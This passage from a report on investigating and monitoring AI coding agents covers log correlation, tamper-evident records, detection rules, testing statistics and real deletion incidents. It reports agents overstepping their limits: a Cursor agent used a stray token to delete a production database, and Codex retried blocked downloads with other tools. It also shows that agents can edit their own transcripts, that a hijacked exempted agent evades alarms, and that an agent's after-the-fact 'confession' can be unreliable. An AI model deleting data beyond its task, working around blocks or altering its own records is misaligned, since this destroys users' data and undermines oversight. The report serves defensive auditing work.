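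Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that auditd and eBPF record individual system calls but can't relate them to what an agent was doing. Starting the AWS CLI can open hundreds of files, nearly all irrelevant to an investigation. A company would have to choose which calls to record and forward the records to a server. Turning off the recording requires administrator rights, but many developers have those on their own laptops.

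### Matching local and production records

To identify who deleted the bucket, the team has to match the DeleteBucket record with a command on Ana's laptop. Four kinds of information can connect them:

| Information | On the laptop | In CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Process 735 ran from 09:41:22 to 09:41:32 | 09:41:31 |
| Command | `aws s3 rb s3://customer-reports --force` | `userAgent` ends in `s3.rb`, bucket is `customer-reports` |
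| Session | Claude Code's session ID | Role session named `ana` |
| Request ID | Usually missing | An ID from AWS |

Before comparing times, the team should check that the clocks agree. Ana's lookup is useful for this because it sent a single request. The process started at 09:41:06 and CloudTrail recorded the request at 09:41:07, so the laptop's clock is probably right to within a second or two. The deletion times are also consistent with this, since the DeleteBucket request came near the end of the process, after the requests to delete the files.

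Process 735 is the only command on the laptop that matches both the time and the bucket's name, and its chain of parent processes leads to Claude Code. The team can then use the command's text and time to find the matching `tool_result` event. Claude Code gives each tool call an ID, which also appears in the call's decision event and in the data passed to hooks. Another ID, `prompt.id`, links all the events that followed from one prompt, so the team can trace the command back to Ana's question about the failed job. Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so software that connects telemetry to transcripts may stop working after an update.

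A request ID would be the most direct way to match a local record to a CloudTrail event. AWS assigns one to each request and returns it with the response, but the AWS CLI doesn't normally display it when a command succeeds, so a company that wants these IDs has to capture them on the laptop. Claude Code's telemetry also has a `request_id` field, but it identifies a request to the model and will not match anything in CloudTrail.

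A shared session identifier would also make the match much easier. If the agent used its own AWS role, the company could put Claude Code's session ID in the role's session name. Claude Code's tracing feature passes shell commands an identifier for the current tool call in an environment variable. The company's own deployment tools could copy that identifier into the production log, although the production system could not verify it.

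The team should also check CloudTrail requests against the laptop's process records. If a request made with Ana's access key has no matching process, either the laptop failed to record a command or someone, possibly an attacker who stole the key, used it on another machine.

### An ambiguous match

Suppose that on another morning the `orders` database restarts and customers can't place orders for several minutes. Ana had typed `aws rds reboot-db-instance` to fix slow queries. Half a second later, her agent ran the same command on the same database while investigating connection errors in a staging job.

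CloudTrail contains two restart requests, both timestamped 09:44:18. One succeeded, and the other failed because the database was already restarting. Both have the same access key, network address, `userAgent` and parameters. Process ancestry shows that Ana started one command and the agent started the other, but either command could have sent either request.

Ana's command started half a second earlier, so her request probably reached AWS first, but variation in the AWS CLI's startup time could have reversed the order. The team could test this by running pairs of harmless lookups half a second apart. If the earlier lookup finished first in 80 out of 100 trials, the timing would give odds of 4 to 1 that Ana's command restarted the database, leaving a 20 percent chance that the other command did.

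The output of the agent's command would show which command caused the restart. If the transcript contains the error about a database that was already restarting, Ana's command caused it. The `tool_result` event should also report a failure, and the company may have had its copy of that event before anyone knew there would be an investigation. If both records are missing, the team should report the 4 to 1 estimate rather than assign the restart to the command with the closer timestamp.

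### The agent's control over its own records

These matches are only as reliable as the local records. Li and colleagues examined this problem in their October 2026 comparison of coding agents with operating systems. They analysed all 116 mechanisms using product documentation, source code and earlier research, then tested 25 of them in thirteen experiments. The results agreed with their analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2.

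A coding agent's software writes the transcript to files that the agent's own tools can modify, whereas an operating system's kernel writes an audit log that the programs it monitors can't change. In the experiments, Claude Code and Codex CLI could change their transcripts in the mode that skips approvals. Gemini CLI blocked the changes, but with a filter that serves another purpose. All three products also accepted an altered transcript as genuine when they resumed a session.

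Like Li and colleagues' other experiments, this one doesn't show how often agents do so in ordinary work. They used a single model in non-interactive sessions and tied their results to particular product versions. They relied on their own analysis to judge the 84 mechanisms that had no supporting experiment or published source.

Nothing suggests that Ana's agent altered its transcript, and for an accident like hers the team can reasonably start from it. The team should still compare it with records the agent did not write, such as process records and CloudTrail. Ana can also edit any file that belongs to her account, so if she were under suspicion, a transcript that had never left her laptop would be weak evidence for or against her.

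Li and colleagues call for recording every tool call in a log that the agent can't write to, and for linking each action to the input that caused it. Claude Code's `prompt.id` provides part of that link by connecting the deletion to Ana's question. It doesn't identify the error message about leftover files, which led the agent to the reports bucket.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. A transcript on a laptop is an example. Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. A company can approximate this by sending records to a server where the laptop's credentials only let it add entries. Ana and her agent could then stop sending new records but could not remove the ones that had already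 arrived.

Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone edits the fourth of ten records, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the fifth record, and so on through the tenth. A person who controls the whole log can recompute every hash, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider check the records without relying on the system that produced them.

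Zhang's system for agents on personal computers arranges the hashes in a tree. To check one entry, an investigator needs only the hashes along its branch, not every later entry. With 10,000 entries, that takes 14 32-byte hashes, or 448 bytes. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrator rights could stop the system, change the stored data and rebuild the tree. Many developers have those rights on their own laptops, so the system protects Ana's records from her agent more than from Ana herself.

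Recording an agent's actions adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action before it runs and write a protected record, and Zhang reports less than 1.3 milliseconds per action. A developer would hardly notice either delay, because an agent often waits several seconds for the model.

None of these methods can show that a log is complete. If the recording software had been off from 09:30 to 09:45, the hash chain would still be intact but would not include the deletion. A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish an event that did not happen from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the beginning and end of each stage of the agent's work.

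Claude Code numbers the events from each running copy in order, so a company that receives events 40 and 42 knows to look for 41. Regular messages confirming that the software is still running would reveal a longer interruption. Neither method would reveal a command that never passed through the agent's software, which is another reason to compare the laptop's records with CloudTrail or the log of a broker that the company controls.

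### Secrets and monitoring at work

A complete transcript of an agent's work includes its commands and the contents of files it has read, which may contain passwords or customers' data. When Li and colleagues asked agents to read a secret belonging to another program on the same machine, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it every time. Such data may remain in the transcript even after the original file is deleted, as the researchers found when they deleted an agent's notes file.

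Secrets can also spread through commands. If Ana includes a database password in a command, it may end up in her shell history and in the endpoint software's records on a central server. If the agent writes the command, Claude Code's detailed telemetry sends the full command, including the password. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves a rule in her settings file, and publishing that file exposes any key the rule contains.

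Anthropic advises companies to turn on detailed logging only if the receiving server is approved to hold the logged content, and to filter out sensitive values. Some of the options record more than they appear to. Turning on logging of prompt text also logs the text of the model's replies, unless the company sets a separate option. Another option exports the full requests to the model, including the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

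These records also let an employer watch its developers closely. Claude Code's telemetry can include a developer's email address and the time she spends typing prompts and reading replies. A manager could use this data, collected for security, to judge how hard someone works. Prompts may contain personal remarks or questions that a developer would not ask in front of her employer. Depending on the country, the company may have to inform its staff or consult their representatives before it collects this information.

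A company can reduce the intrusion by sending commands and approval decisions to a central server and leaving prompts on the laptop, where investigators open them only after an incident. The server's records would then show that Ana's agent deleted the bucket under a standing rule. To learn whether she had asked for the deletion, the team would have to rely on the laptop's transcript, which she and the agent could both change and Claude Code might delete after 30 days.

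## Detecting harm when an agent's behaviour varies

Matching local and production records can show that Ana's agent deleted the bucket, but only after the reports are gone. To prevent another loss, the company has to recognise a harmful command before it takes effect, or soon enough to stop the ones that follow. Security teams usually rely on detection rules, baselines and testing before release. All three work best on software that behaves the same way each time, but coding agents' behaviour varies.

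### Why an agent's commands change

A script's behaviour may vary from day to day, but a reviewer can list its calls from the code because a programmer wrote every possibility in advance. A reviewer can't list an agent's commands this way because the model generates them while the agent runs.

A model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical input should produce identical output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) explains that the output often still varies because servers process requests in batches and divide the arithmetic between processors, which can change the rounding slightly. A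 tiny rounding difference can make a different token the most probable.

Each command an agent generates depends on the text it has already generated, so one changed token can alter everything after it. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same coding tasks, the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

The input changes as well. Ana's agent asked AWS for a list of failed jobs, and the list might have been different ten minutes later. An edit to the project's instructions or a longer conversation beforehand also changes what the model reads. When a command fails, the agent usually tries another, so a brief network fault can lead to commands it would not otherwise have run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that the build and routing behind a hosted model can also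 change at any time while its name stays the same.

AWS describes four ways an agent can misuse its access. The model may misread the request, follow hostile instructions hidden in its input, or reason its way to a wrong conclusion. The fourth is that a tampered MCP server may use its credentials. Ana's agent reasoned its way to a wrong conclusion, as does the agent in an AWS example that studies storage costs, decides that production data is unused, and deletes it to save money.

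### How much repeated runs differ

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents on 200 research questions, ten times per question for each model. The agents had only three tools, yet they averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Mehta also ran agents that worked through the bash shell on 50 coding tasks, five times each. The standard deviation of the number of steps ranged from 18 percent of the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 69 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

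Counting different sequences can exaggerate the variation because, as *GraphACM* points out, it treats two runs as different even if one just contains an extra action. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) instead scored how similar runs were, with 1 meaning identical. Six models each ran 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times. The order of tools scored 0.87 on average, while the inputs that the agents gave those tools scored 0.69. The inputs were even less consistent when requests were vague, scoring 0.52.

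Inputs matter more for a coding agent because its main tool is often the shell. Two runs may both consist of three shell calls even though one lists a bucket and the other deletes it. Yagubyan found that differences in inputs did not predict failure, since many were as trivial as "Alice" and "alice". But that study used simulated office tools, and a different bucket name in a production command changes which data the command affects.

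Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code 660 times with the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among ten runs with the same setup, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. On one task, the count ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million. The number of files the agent opened varied even more.

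Other studies found more consistent results. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6 percent of model-task combinations gave the same result in three runs. *SWE-NFI* (2026) reports that the overall scores of Codex and Claude Code varied little across five runs. The newest models may also be more consistent. In *EvoWeb* (2026), the overall grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8, although each figure comes from only three runs. But *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 scenarios and found that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed 16 of them. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5 percent of tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

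These benchmark results measure how well agents completed their tasks, not which commands they ran. Two runs can fix the same bug with different commands, and a detection rule has to work from the commands. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that a rule written for one run will work on the next.

### Fixed rules and the Sophos data

Suppose Ana's company has a rule that blocks any laptop command containing `aws s3 rb`. An agent could still delete a bucket with `aws s3api delete-bucket` or a few lines of Python, neither of which contains that text. A rule on the DeleteBucket event in CloudTrail would match all three, because AWS receives the same request whichever method the agent uses. But that rule would miss an agent that set an expiry date on the files and left S3 to delete them, because the agent wouldn't send a DeleteBucket request.

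Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* shows the opposite problem, in which harmless work matches a rule. Sophos, which sells endpoint detection software, examined seven days of records from its customers' Windows machines in June 2026. It looked only at rules that had fired on programs started by AI agents. It counted unique machines instead of alerts, so a laptop that triggered a rule a hundred times did not outweigh the rest.

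By that count, 56.2 percent of the blocking hits fell under credential access, which covers attempts to obtain stored passwords and keys. Another 28.8 percent fell under execution, which covers suspicious ways of running code. Sophos also has silent rules, which record activity without blocking it. The largest groups of hits on those rules were evading detection, at 38.5 percent, and the kind of communication attackers use to control a machine, at 34 percent.

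The rule that produced the most credential hits blocks programs that decrypt the passwords and other secrets saved in a browser. One common trigger was a browsing feature in GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents. Sophos considers this use almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should fire, since a thief would decrypt the same data in the same way.

OpenAI's Codex triggered two Sophos rules while trying to download a Python installer from the official Python website. It first used `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that attackers often misuse to download files, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and ten minutes after that with several more variations. Sophos blocked them all. Three seconds later, Codex switched to another Windows tool, `bitsadmin`, and a different rule blocked that too.

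Analysts used to treat this kind of switch as a sign of a human attacker, because a simple malicious script stops when it fails. An agent that retries a harmless download now leaves a similar trail. Blocking only `certutil` would have stopped the first method but not the second.

The sample covers only one week, one operating system and one vendor's customers. The percentages are shares of rule hits, so they don't show what share of agent sessions triggered a rule. Sophos also couldn't always tell what an agent was doing. In one case, Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows runs at login, but Sophos did not have the script's contents. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the change in normal activity is not large yet.

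### The Elastic case

Elastic, another security software company, studied one Mac in July 2026 and could not settle whether the activity on it was harmful. Claude Code was running with a flag that allows it to skip approval prompts. On 23 July, shells it had started logged in to a web address with a username and password and downloaded spending figures. They also opened a tunnel, a connection that gives a program on a laptop a public web address without changing the firewall. To keep the tunnel running, they installed LaunchAgents, small settings files that tell macOS to start a program automatically.

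Several rules fired, including one for agents that install software designed to survive a restart, but none covered the whole sequence. Elastic's analysts had to piece it together from separate alerts. The same machine had been producing other alerts since 20 July.

An intruder may have been using the agent to expose the machine and keep a way back in. The commands sent a password through a free tunnel service that attackers also use, and they repeatedly checked whether the address was responding, much as malware contacts its operator. Alternatively, someone may have built a dashboard of advertising costs and asked the agent to keep it online so they could reach it from elsewhere. The downloaded figures and file names fit this second explanation. A status message in Russian did little to support the first, because it meant only "check" and a Russian-speaking developer could have written it.

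Elastic left both readings open. The developer's prompts might have shown which was correct, but endpoint records don't contain prompts. Even under the harmless reading, there was a security problem, because the tunnel could have exposed a private application to the internet. Elastic therefore recommends treating such activity as serious without calling it an intrusion.

### Baselines of a person's activity

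A baseline requires only a record of what a principal normally does, not a list of dangerous commands. But when an agent shares Ana's login, the baseline combines her behaviour with the agent's.

Suppose Ana sends an average of 40 AWS requests an hour on her own, with a standard deviation of 10. A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, or 70 requests. Once she starts using an agent, the average rises to 150 and the standard deviation to 90, because some sessions need far more requests than others. The threshold rises to 420. A thief who stole Ana's key and sent 300 requests in an hour would have set off the old alarm but not the new one.

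A count of requests would also have missed the deleted bucket, because deleting it took a single DeleteBucket request. A baseline of the actions usually performed under Ana's login might have caught it. If nobody had deleted a bucket under that login for three months, the software could have flagged the first deletion. But an agent that explores unfamiliar services will perform many actions for the first time, and most will be harmless lookups. After the agent has deleted a few test buckets for good reasons, the baseline will treat deletion as normal for Ana's login.

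A separate role for the agent would keep Ana's own baseline narrow. The agent's baseline would still be wide, and a new model could shift it overnight. The company would then have to either handle a surge of alerts while the software relearns what is normal or temporarily make the alerts less sensitive.

Yagubyan proposes comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of an earlier run, since 60 percent of the differences between runs began there. That would detect unusual runs with little computation, but an unusual run isn't necessarily bad. In Mehta's study, agreement between runs at the second step was little or no better than chance at predicting whether the agent would get the right answer. Agents can also be consistently wrong. On 5.5 to 10 percent of Mehta's questions, they took much the same actions every time and gave a wrong answer. Ana's agent began with ordinary lookups,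 so a check on its first two commands would have found nothing to report.

### Testing before release

A company could also test an agent in a copy of its systems before allowing it near production. Suppose it runs 300 trials and the agent never does anything harmful. If the true chance of harm in each trial is *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result by setting the probability of *n* clean trials to 5 percent and solving for the failure rate *p*. The answer is close to 3 divided by *n*, so the method is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 1 percent, or about 100 failures in 10,000 comparable sessions. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

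| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5 |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots. A robot skill that needs a safety stop in 1 percent of attempts would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 trials without one.

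Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment shows how easily a small test could miss a real problem. They ran three agents on two models, for a total of 312 runs, on a task with rules about which data the agent could use for training. The agents broke the rules in ten runs. If every run carried the same risk, a team that tried ten would have a 72 percent chance of seeing no violation. The seven highest scores also came from runs that broke the rules, so a team that kept only its best result could easily have chosen one of them.

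The model fees for a large test may be affordable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that one run of their task cost between $0.08 and $1.86, depending on which agent used the same model. At those prices, 6,000 runs would cost roughly $500 to $11,000. Building thousands of trials that resemble real work would be much harder, because they would need believable customer data, ambiguous file names and a developer who gives incomplete instructions.

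The rule of three also assumes that production sessions resemble the trials. This is less likely to hold after a change of model or permissions, so the company may have to start counting again. An attacker deliberately violates the assumption by searching for an input that makes the agent fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a harm is rare enough, a clean result is uninformative for any test within a given budget. If a vendor claims "0 percent failures" without giving the number of trials, a customer can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about figures that AI developers publish.

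### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate detection rule can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions and 5 of them are harmful. A rule that catches 80 percent of the harmful sessions and fires on 2 percent of the rest would produce 4 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. These figures are illustrative, since neither Sophos nor Elastic published such rates.

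harmful sessions caught = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alarms = 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The security team receives about 204 alerts, of which 4, or about 2 percent, are real. A fifth harmful session triggers no alert. By Bayes' rule, the share of real alerts is this low because harmful sessions are so rare. If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the team needs 51 hours to find the four harmful sessions.

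| Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 204 | 2% |
| 100% | 2% | 205 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 1% | 104 | 4% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 14 | 29% |

The team's workload depends much more on the number of false alarms than on whether a rule catches every harmful session, and agents make false alarms hard to avoid. A programmer can correct a script that keeps triggering a rule, but an agent may trigger it with a slightly different command each time. Analysts who have dismissed fifty alerts in a row may dismiss the next one without looking closely.

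### Exempting known agents

The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to exempt agents from certain rules. Endpoint software can recognise a command's origin from its process ancestry, so a company could ignore every command that originates from Claude Code or Cursor. In the example, that would remove nearly all 200 false alarms, but also the 4 real alerts.

A narrower exemption would sacrifice less detection. The Hacker News, a security news site, suggests limiting exemptions by the parent program, the agent's working folder or the reputation of the site a file comes from. Under such a rule, Codex could have downloaded Python from its official site, but the rule would still have blocked the same command for an unknown address. Sophos has already adjusted an old rule for PowerShell, a Windows command-line shell, because agents were producing text that resembled commands disguised by an attacker.

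Exempting a trusted agent from alarms is safe only if the agent is doing trusted work. The Hacker News also reports that researchers used poisoned input to make a coding agent run an attacker's code. That code would share the agent's process ancestry, so a hijacked copy of an exempted agent such as Claude Code would not set off alarms. A list of known products is also incomplete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes agents that consist of only a short script that calls a model, and these would keep setting off alarms because they are not on the list.

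### Keeping rules for dangerous outcomes

Sophos and Elastic favour keeping rules for activity that is dangerous whoever performs it. Sophos would still block programs that decrypt browser passwords, and Elastic would still raise serious alerts for tunnels and LaunchAgents. Ana's company could keep a similar rule for deleting production buckets. It wouldn't need to know whether Ana or the agent sent the request, or which command produced it.

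This reply means more false alarms but fewer missed disasters. Developers sometimes delete buckets on purpose, and a rule that blocked them could delay a repair during an outage. An alert alone would often come too late. The agent's command took about ten seconds, and no analyst would have read an alert in that time. The company could require a second person to confirm such deletions, which would have saved the reports but would also slow routine work.

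Rules for single outcomes can also miss harm that builds up from permitted steps. For example, an agent may need to read one customer's record to answer a question. If it goes on to read every customer's record, the total is unacceptable even though each request looks acceptable. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions as one of the main unresolved problems in agent security.

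### Judging the whole session

Elastic recommends that analysts look at the whole session before they judge an individual alert. A tunnel on its own might be a developer showing a colleague a draft website, but it deserves more attention if someone also sends a password through it and installs a program that restores the tunnel after a reboot.

Context can make alerts much more informative. Suppose the team adds a second check that confirms 90 percent of the harmful sessions the rule catches and only 5 percent of the false alarms. On average, 3.6 of the 4 real alerts and 10 of the 200 false ones would remain, so about 26 percent of the alerts would be real. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. But an agent that opens a tunnel for a harmless reason may also need a password and a program to keep the tunnel running, so all the warning signs could appear together in a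 harmless session.

The company has to collect and connect records from the laptop, the agent and the production systems, which affects developers' privacy. Detection is also slower, because the context that would explain a command may not exist until after the command has run. In Elastic's case, several days of records still left two possible explanations.

### Limiting what an agent can do

AWS's first principle for agents is to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever the developer intended. The company considers both what the agent needs for its task and how much damage would follow if it used every permission.

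For Ana's agent, the answer would have included deleting every bucket her role could access. The agent could have investigated the failed job with a role that could only read staging logs. AWS recommends granting specific actions on specific resources, such as reading files in one folder, and checking whether a task needs write access. It also suggests restricting which networks and accounts data can move between, because a read-only agent can still leak what it reads.

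Limiting the role's permissions works without predicting the agent's commands. If the role can't delete production buckets, AWS refuses the request whether the agent uses the AWS CLI, Python or some method nobody has thought of. The limit holds only while the agent can't reach a stronger credential, such as Ana's own login.

The company gives up some of the agent's usefulness in return. The agent can't repair production if it can't change it, so Ana would have to apply its suggestions herself. Someone also has to maintain the roles. AWS warns that permissions tend to accumulate as agents gain tools, so a role that started as read-only may be able to delete data a year later. Agents try alternatives so readily that a refused request will often be just a bad guess, which limits its value as a warning.

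Of the four replies, tight permissions would have protected Ana's bucket most reliably. Detection is still needed, because much production work requires an agent that can make changes. Rules that flag dangerous outcomes are most useful for the permissions the agent keeps. Narrow exemptions and session context can make the alerts manageable, as long as the company doesn't exempt the outcomes it most wants to prevent.

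### Whether agents are easier to monitor than people

In some respects a company can observe an agent more closely than it can observe a person. It can record the instruction the agent received, every command it proposed and the output it received. A hook can inspect each command before it runs. Nobody can make a comparable record of what Ana read, considered and rejected before she typed a command, and few employees would accept their employer trying to make one.

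A company can also repeat an agent's session. Suppose it restores a copy of its systems to their state on the morning of the deletion and gives the agent Ana's question 100 times. If the agent deletes the bucket in 3 of those runs, the company learns that the deletion was a recurring risk, with a true rate probably between 0.6 and 8.5 percent. It could then narrow the agent's permissions or change its instructions and run the test again.

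Variation between runs limits what such a test can prove about the original event. A single rerun might not delete anything, which would show only that the agent doesn't always make the mistake. The company would also need the same version of the model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn, and a copy of the systems as they were that morning.

A company that sets up reliable recording in advance may well find an agent easier to monitor than a person. Ana's company had only the default records, including a transcript that both she and the agent could edit.

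## What production incidents left on record

Ana's case is invented, but coding agents have destroyed real production systems. Between December 2025 and April 2026, agents were involved in deletions at PocketOS (a small software company), DataTalks.Club (which runs online courses) and Amazon. In each case, an investigator would want to know whose credential the agent used, what the production system logged and what showed that an agent had acted. The public accounts don't include the production logs, so the answers rest mostly on what founders, employees and companies chose to say.

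### PocketOS and the stored token

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

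The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token, which lets a program send requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a `volumeDelete` request using curl, a general tool for web requests. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

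This did not require anyone to be logged in to Railway, because Crane's token was still valid. Crane had created it so that Railway's CLI could add and remove web domains. Ana's agent, by contrast, depended on a login that would have expired by the evening. A long-lived token in a file keeps working on any machine that has a copy until someone revokes it.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway authenticated the request and carried it out as it would have for a CLI command or an automated deployment job. Neither he nor Crane reproduces Railway's log entry. Railway could have logged the token or the account it belonged to but, as with Ana's login, not whether an agent, a script or a thief had used the token, and by default a curl request is identified only as coming from curl.

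If the token had previously been used only for its narrow purpose of changing domains, a baseline of its activity would have flagged its first volume deletion. The unusual request would also have made Crane a less likely suspect, since Crane could have deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard. It would not have ruled out someone who had stolen the token, and no alert would have arrived in time to save the data.

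The evidence that an agent acted comes from PocketOS. Crane quotes the curl command, presumably from the Cursor session, and the agent's answer when he questioned it afterwards. A full transcript would also show the agent's search for the token.

### What Crane and Railway disagreed about

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab, however, lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

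Both men are partly right. Railway did offer limits by project and environment, but the only option on Abdelwahab's list with finer permissions is OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications. He mentions no ordinary token limited to changing domains. A record of the token's creation, including the options Railway displayed, would show whether Crane chose broad access or received it by default.

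Reports of the recovery mention both 30 hours and 30 minutes, which measure different intervals. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had been in touch and that the data was back. Good Morning America (2026) quotes Crane as saying the restoration took 30 minutes, which Cooper counts from when he and Crane connected.

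Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. He says the customer has all its data again, while Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), in a summary the page labels as AI-generated. The data loss was temporary, but on Saturday customers arrived at rental businesses that could no longer see their bookings. The 30 hours were how long Crane waited for an answer from Railway, not the length of the outage. By the time he wrote about the incident, his customers were working again from the old backup.

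The damage was worse because the request went through Railway's API, which deleted the volume at once. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane published the reply as a confession and called it "the agent on the record, in writing".

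The model generated the reply only after Crane's question, so the reply is not a log of the agent's reasons. The software keeps no record of the calculations behind the earlier command that the model could consult. The model has to construct an explanation, largely from the same transcript a stranger could read. A question that presumes a mistake probably also makes an apology more likely, whatever caused the mistake. The Verge's short item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* likewise advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

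Timing matters too. Anything the model wrote before the command could have influenced the choice, but the confession did not exist yet. It may still be accurate, and it is useful as a list of things to check:

| Claim in the reply | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The agent guessed that only staging was affected | Anything the model wrote before the command |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | The tool calls in the transcript |
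| Nobody asked it to delete anything | Crane's prompts |
| It broke the rules it was given | Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules |

The claim about rules looks overstated even without the transcript. One rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive git commands, but the deletion was a request to Railway's API. It still went against the purpose of that rule, and against another rule that forbids guessing. An investigator who copied the confession into a report, however, would record a breach of a rule that did not literally cover the action.

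Suppose the model would write such a reply 95 percent of the time if it had guessed about staging, and 85 percent of the time if the deletion had another cause, such as a misread volume number. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1, so the reply would hardly change the odds that the model had guessed. A team could estimate the real percentages by restoring the session and asking the question many times. Some versions of the question should suggest a cause that the team knows to be false. If the model agrees with those just as readily, its explanations are poor evidence of what happened.

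Abdelwahab gives a similar explanation, that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. This doesn't independently support the confession, because a deletion request contains nothing about the agent's task. Railway must have learned about the task elsewhere, most likely from Crane.

### Terraform at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, gives a more detailed account of losing his own production database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a command-line tool that creates and deletes cloud resources based on configuration files. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left that file on the old one.

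The deletion took four steps:

1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the production system as if it didn't exist and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He told Claude Code to find and delete the duplicates with the AWS CLI. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer.
3. Claude Code unpacked that folder, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice.
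4. Claude Code ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file.

The command removed the course platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev doesn't say which credential the agent used. He says it ran Terraform and the AWS CLI on his computer and mentions no separate role for it, so it almost certainly used his own AWS access, as Ana's agent used hers. The agent didn't have to search for a token because the tools were already set up to reach production.

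AWS's records were good enough for the recovery. Support staff told Grigorev that the API request had clearly instructed AWS to delete everything, and the database's event list showed a backup made at two o'clock that morning. The records would be much less useful for determining whether Grigorev or the agent ran the command, because `userAgent` normally identifies Terraform, and Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, often ran it himself. The swap of state files that made the cleanup so destructive happened on his laptop, where AWS could not record it.

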